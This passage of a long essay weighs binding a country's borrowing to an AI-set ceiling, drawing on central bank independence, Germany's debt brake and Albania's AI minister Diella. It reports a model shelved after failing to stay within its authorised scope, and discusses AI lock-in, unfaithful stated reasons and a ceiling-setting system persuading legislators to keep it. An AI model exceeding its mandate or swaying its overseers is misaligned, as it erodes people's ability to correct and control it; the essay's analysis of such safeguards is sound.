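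Rothwell describes a family of similar arguments, which treat the people as a single body of past, present and future citizens. She quotes Ronald Dworkin's comparison with a team, whose defeat is each member's defeat even if his own contribution made no difference. Waldron objects that this "strains the credibility" of the ideas of self and agency that precommitment depends on.

If the people is one self across the centuries, Beck's objection no longer applies, because nobody is signing away another person's estates. But the people is then comparable to Parfit's general. A single self that is thinking clearly can countermand its own order, and a people would be doing the same if it removed a ceiling after living with it for six years and finding it harmful. Rubenfeld gives such a people a reason to hesitate before it drops an old commitment, but much less reason for a minority to block the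 change.

The ceiling is also an odd subject for this kind of commitment. A people might well be committed to not leaving unfair debts to its children, but it would honor that commitment by debating what is unfair and acting on the answer. If the AI system supplies a figure every year, citizens only have to accept it. Hohnerlein also thinks, for different reasons, that entrenching economic policy is more problematic than entrenching democratic procedures or rights that secure respect for individuals.

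The political theorist Leah Downey also thinks that self-government takes place over time, but she concludes that legislatures must keep revisiting what they have delegated. In *Our Money* (2024), a book about monetary policy, she calls this iterative governance. In her view, a legislature may use experts as long as it knows its own power over policy and regularly shows it.

Powers decay when nobody uses them. By the eleventh year of the ceiling, few members of parliament would ever have voted on a borrowing limit, and the treasury officials who used to advise on one might have retired. Parliament could still legally override the system's figure, but it would not know what to replace it with. Control after the fact, which Kis relies on, would be of little use by then.

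As a compromise, each new parliament could vote on the system's objective and leave the yearly figures alone between votes. With four-year parliaments, that would mean three votes in the twelve years. Lenders could anticipate the votes, and members would have to learn what the system was doing on their behalf.

### When an arrangement might not end

An expiry date is useful only if the arrangement ends on it. Most human institutions have been too weak to last forever, even when their founders wanted them to, because they depend on officials, who retire, die, lose interest or read old words in new ways. The United States Constitution, usually counted as the oldest written national constitution still in force, took effect in 1789, the year of Jefferson's letter. Americans have amended it 27 times since.

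Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work, could remove these causes of decay. A computer can store a detailed statement of goals and correct every copying error, so the goals need not drift from one generation of officials to the next. If an unforeseen case came up, the institution could run a preserved copy of an early system and ask it what the goals required, much as judges could consult a constitution's framers if they were still alive. They think such an institution could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years if it had enough economic and military power to defend itself. This is lock-in, a state in which an arrangement is practically impossible to change, whatever people later want.

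They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen. William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is more concerned with the near future. In his 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he argues that some choices made this century could have permanent effects, partly because of AI-enforced institutions.

People can live under old constitutions partly because their judges don't know exactly what the drafters meant. A country that could wake its framers and ask them would lose that flexibility. A faithful copy of an 1867 official would have kept women out of the Canadian Senate in 1929 and would still exclude them today.

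The borrowing ceiling is far from lock-in of this sort, since it has no army and depends on treasury officials to enforce it. But a twelve-year term could become much longer through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible. Parliament might make renewal automatic to reassure lenders. The treasury might save money by using software that sells the bonds and blocks any sale above the ceiling. When the twelfth year came, ministers might find that nobody could sell a bond without the system, and that switching it off during a busy year for refinancing would be reckless. They would renew the ceiling for a year, and then perhaps for another.

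None of that requires artificial general intelligence, and the remedies are fairly ordinary. Unless voters have renewed the arrangement, the power to sign for new debt should return to ministers on the last day of the term without any action by the system. Officials outside the system should be able to sell bonds by hand throughout the term. To check that they still can, the treasury could prepare one budget in every four without the system.

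## What happened when democracies bound themselves: central banks and debt limits

Independent central banks and constitutional debt limits are the existing bindings most like the borrowing ceiling, and neither has come close to lock-in. Their history shows whether such a binding holds when someone powerful wants to break it, and whether it restrains the people who adopted it or others.

### Independent banks and low inflation

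The inflation models imply that a country can lower its inflation, without reducing average output, by taking control of interest rates away from politicians. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, tested this on sixteen rich countries. They scored each central bank's independence by averaging two earlier indexes, one based on three features of the laws governing the bank and the other on sixteen. They then compared the scores with each country's economic record, including its average inflation from 1955 to 1988.

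Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. But Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Both findings are roughly what Barro and Gordon's model predicts. Rogoff's model predicts that independence also has a drawback, because his conservative banker lets output fall further in a slump. Countries with independent banks should therefore have had more variable growth, but there was little sign of this.

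Sixteen countries is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show that independence caused the low inflation. A public that hates inflation may both punish governments that allow it and want an independent central bank. The US Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raises this objection, suggesting that such studies may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation. It also questions how researchers turn legal wording into scores and notes that some of the data mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. Most rich countries pegged their currencies to the dollar until the early 1970s, and a bank that has to defend a peg can't freely set its interest rate, even if the law makes it independent.

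Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, looked at what happened within countries after they made their central banks independent. The reforms reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate constraints on their politicians. They had little left to fix where constraints were already strong, and they changed little in practice where constraints were weak. Where inflation fell, government spending tended to rise, which suggests that politicians found another way to get what they wanted.

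If borrowing ceilings work the same way, they would help countries that fall between the thriftiest and the most lawless. Even in those countries, a government that can't sell more bonds may make pension promises instead.

### The fight over the Federal Reserve

The United States has bound itself to a central bank several times. Chief Justice John Roberts began his opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Cook* (2026) with the Continental Congress, which printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. He wrote that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands", and it gave the job of keeping the currency sound to a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. This is close to Ulysses' case, because the body that had misused the power gave it up itself.

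The first two American central banks had charters with expiry dates. Congress let the first charter lapse in 1811, but chartered a second bank in 1816 after severe financial instability following the War of 1812. President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the second charter in 1832, and once that charter expired the country had no central bank until Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Expiry dates let Americans change their minds, as Jefferson wanted, but restoring a central bank took up to five years the first time and about eighty the second.

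The president appoints the Federal Reserve's seven governors, with the Senate's consent, to staggered 14-year terms and can remove them only "for cause". Congress wrote this protection into an ordinary statute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could repeal it. The statute therefore binds the president much more tightly than it binds Congress.

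Donald Trump, who wants lower interest rates, tried to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in August 2025. He accused her of making false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the board, which she denies. No president had tried to remove a governor in the bank's 111 years. A federal court ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four.

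The majority held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, and that Cook should have had notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Roberts argued that if any past misstep were enough to justify removal, a governor would have it on his mind whenever he voted. The Court did not decide whether Trump had cause to remove Cook.

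On the same day, the Court let Trump fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission and held that presidents must generally be able to remove senior executive officers at will. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far. The majority justified the exception by saying that the Fed resembles the central banks of the founding era. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. If Congress created an American version of the borrowing ceiling by statute and put officials in charge of it, there would be no similar eighteenth-century institution to justify protecting them from removal.

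Trump tried again in October by setting up a committee to investigate Cook. Its members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary, and his appointee to lead the agency that enforces equal opportunity at work. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), the committee is meant to give Cook notice and a chance to respond, as the Supreme Court required. On 17 November her lawyers declined the invitation, calling the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". The law firm Ballard Spahr's note *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December. If Trump then dismisses her, the courts will probably have to decide what counts as cause.

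The administration also pressured Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve until May 2026. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of him over the cost of renovating two buildings. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job for now* (2026) reports that the department dropped the investigation after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee for chair. Powell then stayed on as an ordinary governor, which stopped Trump from filling his seat.

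So far the Federal Reserve has kept its independence where it matters most, in setting interest rates. In September 2026 it raised rates for the first time in three years, to about 3.9 per cent, under Kevin Warsh, the chair Trump himself had chosen. Trump objected, but in early December investors expected another rise within days, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth*.

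But the statute held only with the help of a five-to-four ruling, a senator willing to defy his own party's president, and a former chair willing to take a lesser job. These people could have chosen otherwise, just as Ulysses' crew could have untied him. Some forms of influence also break no law. Trump has admitted phoning Warsh before interest-rate decisions, and on 3 December he said Warsh had called him that morning to praise the economy. A score based on statutes, like the one Alesina and Summers used, would be the same for the Federal Reserve in 2026 as in 2024.

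The bank's independence hasn't kept inflation on target either. *Time for Warsh to be himself*, a Business Times column from early December, counted 67 consecutive months of inflation above the 2 per cent goal. The lower rates Trump wants would probably have pushed inflation higher, so this record doesn't help his case. But it does show that a government can be bound to a delegate and still not get the result the delegate is supposed to deliver.

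### Germany's debt brake

Germany put a limit on borrowing, known as the debt brake, into its constitution in 2009, soon after the financial crisis, under a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. The rule caps the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for booms and slumps) at 0.35 per cent of national income. Parliament can suspend it in an emergency, but needs a two-thirds majority to change it. In a normal year before the pandemic, the rule allowed a little over 10 billion euros of new borrowing, according to taz's *Kommission zur Schuldenbremse*.

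In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court enforced the debt brake by stopping a government led by the Social Democrats from moving 60 billion euros of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund. The Christian Democrats, by then in opposition, had brought the case. They won the February 2025 election after campaigning to keep the debt brake.

On 18 March 2025, the outgoing parliament voted 513 to 207 to loosen the rule, before the newly elected one had met. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who were about to form a coalition, passed the amendment with the Greens' support. It exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of national income and allowed a separate fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate neutrality. It also let the states together run a structural deficit of up to 0.35 per cent of national income.

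The new parliament might have refused. The far-right AfD and the Left had together won 216 of its 630 seats, just over a third. The Left disliked the debt brake but did not want to borrow for weapons, while the AfD wanted to keep the brake. The incoming coalition avoided bargaining with either party by holding the vote in the old parliament.

The Christian Democrats' conduct fits Seip's remark that in politics people try only to bind others. They enforced the limit against their rivals and relaxed it weeks before it would have bound them. But they had also helped to adopt it in 2009 while they were in government, and so had the Social Democrats, whom it later restrained. And between the election and the vote, Europeans had new reasons to doubt that the United States would defend them. The timing of the vote is therefore consistent with both Seip's remark and a change of mind in response to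 news, like that of Parfit's general, who countermands his order after a scout reports in the night.

The borrowing ceiling's override would have blocked this manoeuvre, because it requires votes in two successive sessions. The old parliament could have held the first vote, but the new one would have held the second. The AfD and the Left won a share of seats equal to about 103 in a chamber of 300, where 101 are enough to keep the ceiling in place. Whether blocking the manoeuvre counts in the rule's favour depends on whether Germany was right to borrow to rearm.

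A two-thirds rule also protects exceptions, as the later attempt to reform the debt brake shows. The government appointed a commission of fifteen politicians and academics to reform it. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *15 Experten, drei Empfehlungen*, most of them thought a cap on the structural deficit was a suitable instrument, and they agreed that defence spending should eventually come back under it. The camp close to the Christian Democrats wanted to bring it back between 2029 and 2035, while the camp close to the Social Democrats wanted until 2040. The commission finished in July 2026 with three rival proposals. The exemptions, including the defence exemption that nearly everyone on the commission wanted to phase out, will stay until two-thirds of parliament can agree on a proposal.

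The commission had also considered what its members called a breathing debt brake, which was close to the borrowing ceiling but without the AI. A mathematical formula would have set a new limit on the deficit every year, using total debt, economic growth and agreed targets for reducing debt, according to the news agency report *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse*. The formula did not settle the argument, because somebody still had to choose how much debt it should allow. The Christian Democrats' side wanted to keep the structural limits at 0.35 per cent for the federal government and 0.35 per cent for the states until debt fell to 60 per cent of national income. The Social Democrats' side wanted another 0.8 per cent for investment, making 1.5 per cent in all. The economists Philippa Sigl-Glöckner and Isabella Weber wanted full employment to count as well. Their proposal objected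 to putting elected politicians in constitutional handcuffs, according to the agency report *Schuldenbremsen-Kommission* (2026).

Debt limits also seem to require countries to give up more than independent central banks do. Alesina and Summers found little sign that countries with independent central banks gave up growth or jobs for lower inflation. Germany kept its debt low by the standards of rich countries, but taz blames this for a lack of public investment and gives the decaying railway network as an example. Slow planning is probably also partly to blame for the state of the railways. Still, a country that borrows less than it otherwise would has to tax more or do without something, whereas hardly anyone wants high inflation.

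### Tucker's conditions for delegating

In his 2018 book *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters can't remove. A 2018 review in The American Interest, also titled *Unelected Power*, lists his five conditions.

1. The goal is clear, and people can monitor whether the delegate is meeting it.
2. Parties of every kind support the goal strongly, and keep supporting it over time.
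3. Politicians have, or could have, trouble committing themselves to it.
4. There are accepted instruments for pursuing the goal, and people confidently expect them to work.
5. Pursuing the goal doesn't generally require big choices about who gains and who loses, or shift the balance of political power.

The economists' argument for self-binding covers only the third condition. Tucker explains in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that this isn't enough, because every part of government has trouble keeping its commitments, and if that alone justified delegation, a country could hand over nearly everything. The borrowing ceiling meets this condition, since lenders have good reason to doubt what future parliaments will do, but many proposals that nobody wants would meet it too.

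It does badly on monitoring. People can see that American inflation is above 2 per cent even if they don't know what the Federal Reserve should do about it. Nobody could check in the same way whether a ceiling keeps "the debt sustainable without needless harm to growth". In the early 1990s New Zealand's government set its central bank precise goals in a contract and let the bank choose how to reach them. The referendum could likewise specify a target, such as a debt of 60 per cent of national income after twelve years, though voters would have to wait that long to learn whether it had been met.

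In his *Unelected Power* lecture slides, Tucker (2023) also argues that a precise goal limits how far politicians can shape policy by choosing who runs an agency. The struggle over Cook's seat suggests that the Federal Reserve's goals leave plenty of room for this, because Trump evidently expects a different board to set different rates. If an AI system were given a vague mandate over borrowing, politicians would struggle in the same way over which system to install.

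A 55 per cent vote in one referendum is weak evidence of lasting support across parties. The evidence from Germany is much stronger, since two large rival parties adopted the debt brake together and most of the commission still favoured some limit seventeen years later. But they agreed only that there should be a limit, and the AI system would have to produce a number.

The instrument would work in a narrow sense, because a country can't sell bonds that its treasury officials refuse to sell. But politicians may find a way to borrow outside the limit, as Germany's did with the infrastructure fund.

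The last condition is the hardest for the borrowing ceiling to meet. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of what a country shouldn't delegate, and borrowing is largely a decision about who pays tax and when. In Germany, the choice between 0.7 and 1.5 per cent determines how much of the cost of railways today's taxpayers pay and how much they leave to their children.

Supporters of the ceiling can reply that central banks fail this condition too, because a rise in interest rates hurts people with mortgages and helps savers. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* argues that strictly applying Tucker's condition would mean ending central bank independence, and that this would be as bad as leaving the distributive effects of monetary policy unchecked. So perhaps the condition is too strict.

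I think the reply shows that the condition is a matter of degree, but the ceiling still doesn't meet it. A central bank can pursue 2 per cent inflation without deciding how much savers deserve. The gains and losses are side effects, and parliament can offset some of them through taxes and benefits. An AI system that decides how much this year's voters may leave for later ones to pay is also deciding how to divide the bill between them, and parliament would have to get past the ceiling to offset that decision.

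Kis's test suggests a narrower delegation, in which parliament decides how much risk is acceptable and the AI system only calculates the ceiling. This would also meet more of Tucker's conditions. But parliament would still have to agree on the numbers that Germany's commission disagreed about. If it couldn't, and left the choice to an AI system, there would be a ceiling but still no agreement.

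## What changes when the binding is carried out by an AI

A formula like the one the German commission considered is not a delegate. An AI system could do the same arithmetic, but it could also do much more, so binding a country to an AI can mean several different things. In terms of the Ulysses story, the system could be the rope, applying a formula that people have already fixed; the crew, following their instructions in cases they did not foresee; the captain, setting the course; or a Siren, shaping what the people want.

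### The rope

Suppose the referendum fixes the borrowing ceiling at 3 per cent of national income, minus 1 percentage point for every 20 points by which public debt exceeds 60 per cent. With debt at 80 per cent, the government may borrow 2 per cent. Any voter can check this with pen and paper, and nobody has to decide what counts as needless harm to growth. This makes the fifth premise of the argument for the ceiling, that the system carries out the people's decision rather than its own, about as secure as it can be.

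The seventh premise, however, was that an AI system sets the ceiling more reliably than a fixed rule. In this role the system is a fixed rule, with the same faults. If a slump cuts national income by 5 per cent, debt rises from 80 to about 84 per cent of national income without any new borrowing, and the formula lowers the ceiling to 1.8 per cent just when the country needs to borrow more.

A spreadsheet could do all this, but it couldn't find hidden debts. An AI system could read the accounts of every public body each month and notice, for example, that the state railway had taken out a government-guaranteed loan. Officials would still have to decide whether the loan counted towards the debt ceiling. This would make the ceiling harder to evade without giving the system any say over where it is set.

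### The crew

There is a good case for giving an AI system instructions and letting it apply them to new situations. The instructions could run to hundreds of pages, with worked examples for a war, a banking collapse or a falling birth rate, and the system could consult all of them every year. A human board would find this harder, and its members would change several times in twelve years.

Engineers can also test an AI system for consistency before it has any power. They can give it the same public accounts twice, changing only the name of the governing party. If the ceiling it sets changes by more than it does when the name stays the same, the system is favouring a party. This test would not work on a central banker, who would notice that the accounts were the same.

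An AI system also has no career or personal finances that could be used to influence it, whereas a Federal Reserve governor can be investigated over old mortgage applications or may hope for a job at a bank after leaving office.

The AI could also record its reasons for every ceiling. Language models can give plausible justifications that have little to do with how they reached an answer, but auditors could test the stated reasons. If the system reported that it had lowered the ceiling because interest costs had risen, they could run it again with lower interest costs and everything else unchanged. If the ceiling stayed the same, the rise in interest costs was not the real reason.

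These advantages support the seventh premise, about reliability, more than the fifth, because a system that follows instructions in unforeseen cases has to interpret them. Waldron raised the same objection about judges. AI developers acknowledge this. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to relying on strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Where the text is unclear, it wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the wording and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions, which is similar to the advice Ronald Dworkin gave judges.

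OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI ranks instructions by the authority of whoever gives them. OpenAI's own basic rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier.

A crew that followed this last rule would untie Ulysses, because his order on deck and his plea at the mast both come from the captain, and the plea comes later. To keep him tied up, somebody would have to enter the first order at a higher level, as the developer's instruction, and treat the plea as coming from an ordinary user. The borrowing ceiling would need the same arrangement. The text approved by referendum would have to outrank anything a minister typed in later, and a successful override would have to change the instructions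 at that higher level. This is feasible, but whoever controls access to that level could change the ceiling without winning a vote.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these documents for general-purpose assistants. A country could commission something stricter for its treasury, but stricter instructions would help only where the people had agreed on something. Both companies want a model to look for the intention behind an unclear instruction. If supporters and opponents of the railway accepted a vague phrase because each side could read it in its own way, they had no shared intention for the model to find.

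### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet to oversee public procurement, largely because it has no career to protect. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online portal. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama said that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The government played parliament a recorded speech in which Diella's avatar claimed to have no ambitions or personal interests.

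A year later, it was still unclear what part Diella played in public tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was still in development, and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. A system at that stage can hardly have been choosing who wins contracts. Its actual work has been on the portal, where 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* credits it with about 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents.

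Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The government has never named a person legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition Democratic Party took the matter to the Constitutional Court. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, the party objects to giving public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices.

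Prosecutors accuse senior officials of that agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. When IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) appeared in August, nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color also found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing, so the case is no evidence that the system is corrupt. But even if the accused are all innocent, a delegate that can't take bribes still depends on people who can, because people write its specifications, supply its data and can switch it off.

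Rama has since changed the plan. On 17 November 2026, he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, the public broadcaster reported (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". The new procurement model gives AI useful clerical jobs. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI analyses risk and prepares documents, while Diella keeps a virtual file on each business.

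Manual checking is clearly better than a process closed off inside a machine. But Rama changed the plan easily, which shows that Diella never bound him. He wanted it to restrain the officials who award contracts, but he kept the power to redesign it. Albania has therefore not tested whether a country can bind itself to an AI, or even whether an AI can keep procurement honest.

### Changing the delegate after the vote

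Even a country with honest engineers would have to decide which version of the system it had bound itself to. Suppose voters approve the borrowing ceiling in March, after months of published trials, and the company that supplies the system retrains it in June. The name and instructions stay the same, but on the same accounts the old version allowed borrowing of 3 per cent of national income and the new one allows 2.6 per cent. In an economy of 1 trillion euros, the update cuts the year's permitted borrowing by 4 billion euros, a change that nobody voted for and perhaps nobody intended.

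This is a more serious problem for the fifth premise than ordinary interpretation. A drinker who hands his keys to a friend knows who will interpret his instructions later that night. When an AI carries out the binding, someone else can replace it partway through with a different AI that looks the same.

The developer also keeps some authority over the system even when it leaves the system unchanged. Claude's constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when the parties who instruct Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic bases this on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for training and overseeing the model, and not on any claim to special wisdom. The arrangement is sensible for a company selling an assistant to millions of customers, but a country that used the ordinary product would be one of those customers, so its constitution would rank below a company's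 on questions of safety.

The country could instead keep a copy of a model on its own computers and forbid any changes for twelve years. Voters would then have the delegate they approved, but they could not correct its mistakes. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so the model would be far out of date by the twelfth year, and engineers who know how to repair it might be hard to find.

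A better compromise would be to treat a new version like a new central bank governor. Before it took over, the treasury would run both versions on the past twenty years' accounts and publish every difference. If their ceilings differed by more than, say, 0.1 per cent of national income in any year, the new version would need parliament's approval. This wouldn't catch differences that appear only in a new kind of crisis, but parliaments can't be sure how a new governor would act in one either.

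The developer could also bind itself. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six levels of public control over an AI organisation's decisions. At level 0 the company decides alone, and at level 1 it hears recommendations from a democratic process, such as an assembly of citizens chosen by lot, and interprets them as it likes. At level 2 the assembly writes rules that take effect unless the company vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the company loses the veto. At level 4 it precommits to starting such a process automatically when a certain condition is met, and at level 5 it hands over decisions about when and how to use these processes. The company can also limit how long the commitment lasts, for instance to two years.

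At level 4, a company could promise that any update to the borrowing system would automatically go to an assembly whose decision would bind the company. For now this is a proposal, and existing practice is much more modest. Ovadya and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles that an AI system should follow. The company trained a research model on the resulting principles, but used only one of them to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that moving up the levels too fast can bind an organisation to a badly made decision.

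Such a promise would need legal force, because a promise the company could withdraw whenever it liked would do little to bind it.

### A crew that does more than it was told

Unlike the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast, which could only hold or snap, his crew could choose whether to keep a commitment. They obey him perfectly at the Sirens' island. Later in the same book of the *Odyssey*, they swear not to touch the cattle of the Sun god, but when the wind keeps them on his island and their food runs out, they kill the best of the cattle while Ulysses sleeps.

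An AI system that can act as well as answer might also exceed its orders. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI is one of the world's most experienced developers, so a finance ministry could not assume that a capable system would keep to its mandate just because the mandate was clear.

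The case is only indirect evidence about borrowing, because a system that sets a ceiling needs very little power to act. It could run on a computer with no outside connection, read the accounts, and print a number and a report. Human officials could do everything else, and they could ignore anything more that it printed. OpenAI also deserves credit for finding the problem in tests before the public release and acting on the result.

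But there would be pressure to give the system more powers. To catch hidden debts, it would need access to the records of every public body. To stop ministers evading the ceiling, the treasury might let it block bond sales directly, which would move the arrangement closer to lock-in. Each new power would make the ceiling harder to evade, but would also increase the damage the system could do by exceeding its authority. For example, if it could stop any payment it classified as disguised borrowing, it could stop pensions by mistake.

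The safest design therefore leaves the last step to officials, who can refuse a payment only on grounds that the law lists. This sacrifices some of the reliability that was the reason for using a machine, because a minister can pressure officials, who have careers to protect.

### The captain

If a country couldn't agree on how much debt was too much, and told an AI system to work out the right answer, the system would be choosing the limit itself, with no instructions about what it should be. Some people will find this attractive, because the politicians have failed to agree and the system may know more economics than any of them.

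The fifth premise fails completely here because there was no decision for the system to carry out, so the conclusion that the referendum was an act of self-binding fails too. Ulysses had already decided to go home when he gave his order. If he had instead told his crew to take the ship wherever they thought best, they would not have been holding him to a decision.

The seventh premise is also doubtful. Until someone specifies what the ceilings are for, nobody can tell whether the system sets them reliably, even if it has a good forecasting record.

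A country could give its system this role unintentionally by approving a vague mandate. In an economy of 1 trillion euros, a mandate that could justify any ceiling between 1 and 4 per cent of national income leaves 30 billion euros a year to the system's choice, so the system is setting the policy, whatever its title. If the mandate could justify only ceilings between 2.9 and 3.1 per cent, it leaves 2 billion, and the system is still mostly carrying out the country's decision.

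The drafters could measure this before the referendum by giving their text and the same set of accounts to several AI models and several panels of economists, and asking each for a ceiling. They should also ask which other ceilings the text would allow, because models trained in similar ways might agree on a number for reasons unrelated to the mandate. If the answers ranged from 1 to 4 per cent, voters should know that before voting. The drafters could then narrow the mandate, or admit that the main decision was still open and leave it to parliament.

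### The Siren

In the *Odyssey*, the crew and the Sirens are separate, and wax in the crew's ears stops them from hearing the Sirens' song. An AI system could play both roles, because the system that sets the ceiling might also explain it to voters and members of parliament, and a good enough explanation could change what they want.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI systems are, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

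| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the average for AI. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

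In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across all the groups, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

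The effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in the political experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes about subjects many of them knew little about, whereas members of parliament have advisers, party loyalties and less patience. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

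Even so, persuasion of this kind threatens the eighth premise, that the override leaves the people with the final say. A persuader who wants to break the ceiling has to win a two-thirds vote twice, and if the votes are a year apart, most of the effect of the first conversations will have worn off by the second vote. A persuader who wants to keep the ceiling only has to win over 101 members once, and can talk to them the night before the vote. The delay therefore protects the country from a passing enthusiasm for borrowing, but not in the same way from one for the system.

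The system could influence these votes without aiming to. If its developers treated few overrides as a sign of success and trained it accordingly, they would reward it for explanations that members found convincing, whether or not its ceilings were right. The developers could also influence the votes on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

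Conversation with an AI could instead make the second premise, about the people's good judgment, more plausible. A voter who discussed public debt at length with an accurate system before the referendum would probably understand the question better. But the models in the experiments varied widely in accuracy, and some were much less accurate than the human persuaders. If the system's supplier ran the conversations, voters would also have good reason to suspect the result.

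The experiments suggest a modern version of the wax, in which the system that sets the ceiling would publish one report a year, of limited length, and would not talk to voters or members about it. Other people could question the report, and an independent office would check its claims. Members who wanted an AI system to explain the subject could use one from another supplier. Even an AI no more persuasive than a coached debating champion could mislead members with a short report, but they would have time to think and to hear the other side.

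### Tying ourselves up against AI

Some people use the Ulysses story for the opposite purpose. In the short online essay *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, AI is the Sirens' song, promising breakthroughs and extraordinary rewards, and the rocks are a risk to human existence. The essay proposes that people choose limits now, while they still can, that would let them enjoy the benefits and survive.

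In one respect, this case is closer to the story of Ulysses than the borrowing ceiling is. Ulysses knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, and the essay similarly assumes that people will find it harder to refuse the next AI system once they have enjoyed the last. If that is true, the people setting the limits can foresee their own temptation, so the second premise of the self-binding argument applies well here.

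It is harder to say who would enforce the limits. The essay doesn't specify particular limits or enforcers, and it ends with a possible problem for its Ulysses metaphor. Once his crew has untied him, Ulysses might order them to turn the ship round, and if they refuse, he might hire ignorant sailors who will. A company could do something similar by replacing staff who objected to a release. OpenAI showed restraint when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not precommit, because it kept the power to reverse the decision.

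A pact would also have to bind more than one country. If one country limited its AI companies and others didn't, its companies would lose business while the risk remained. Each government might sincerely want limits for everyone but refuse to be the only one to accept them. This is more a coordination problem than a case of weakness of will. Seip's remark about binding others would apply to any government that proposed limits its rivals had already reached but it had not.

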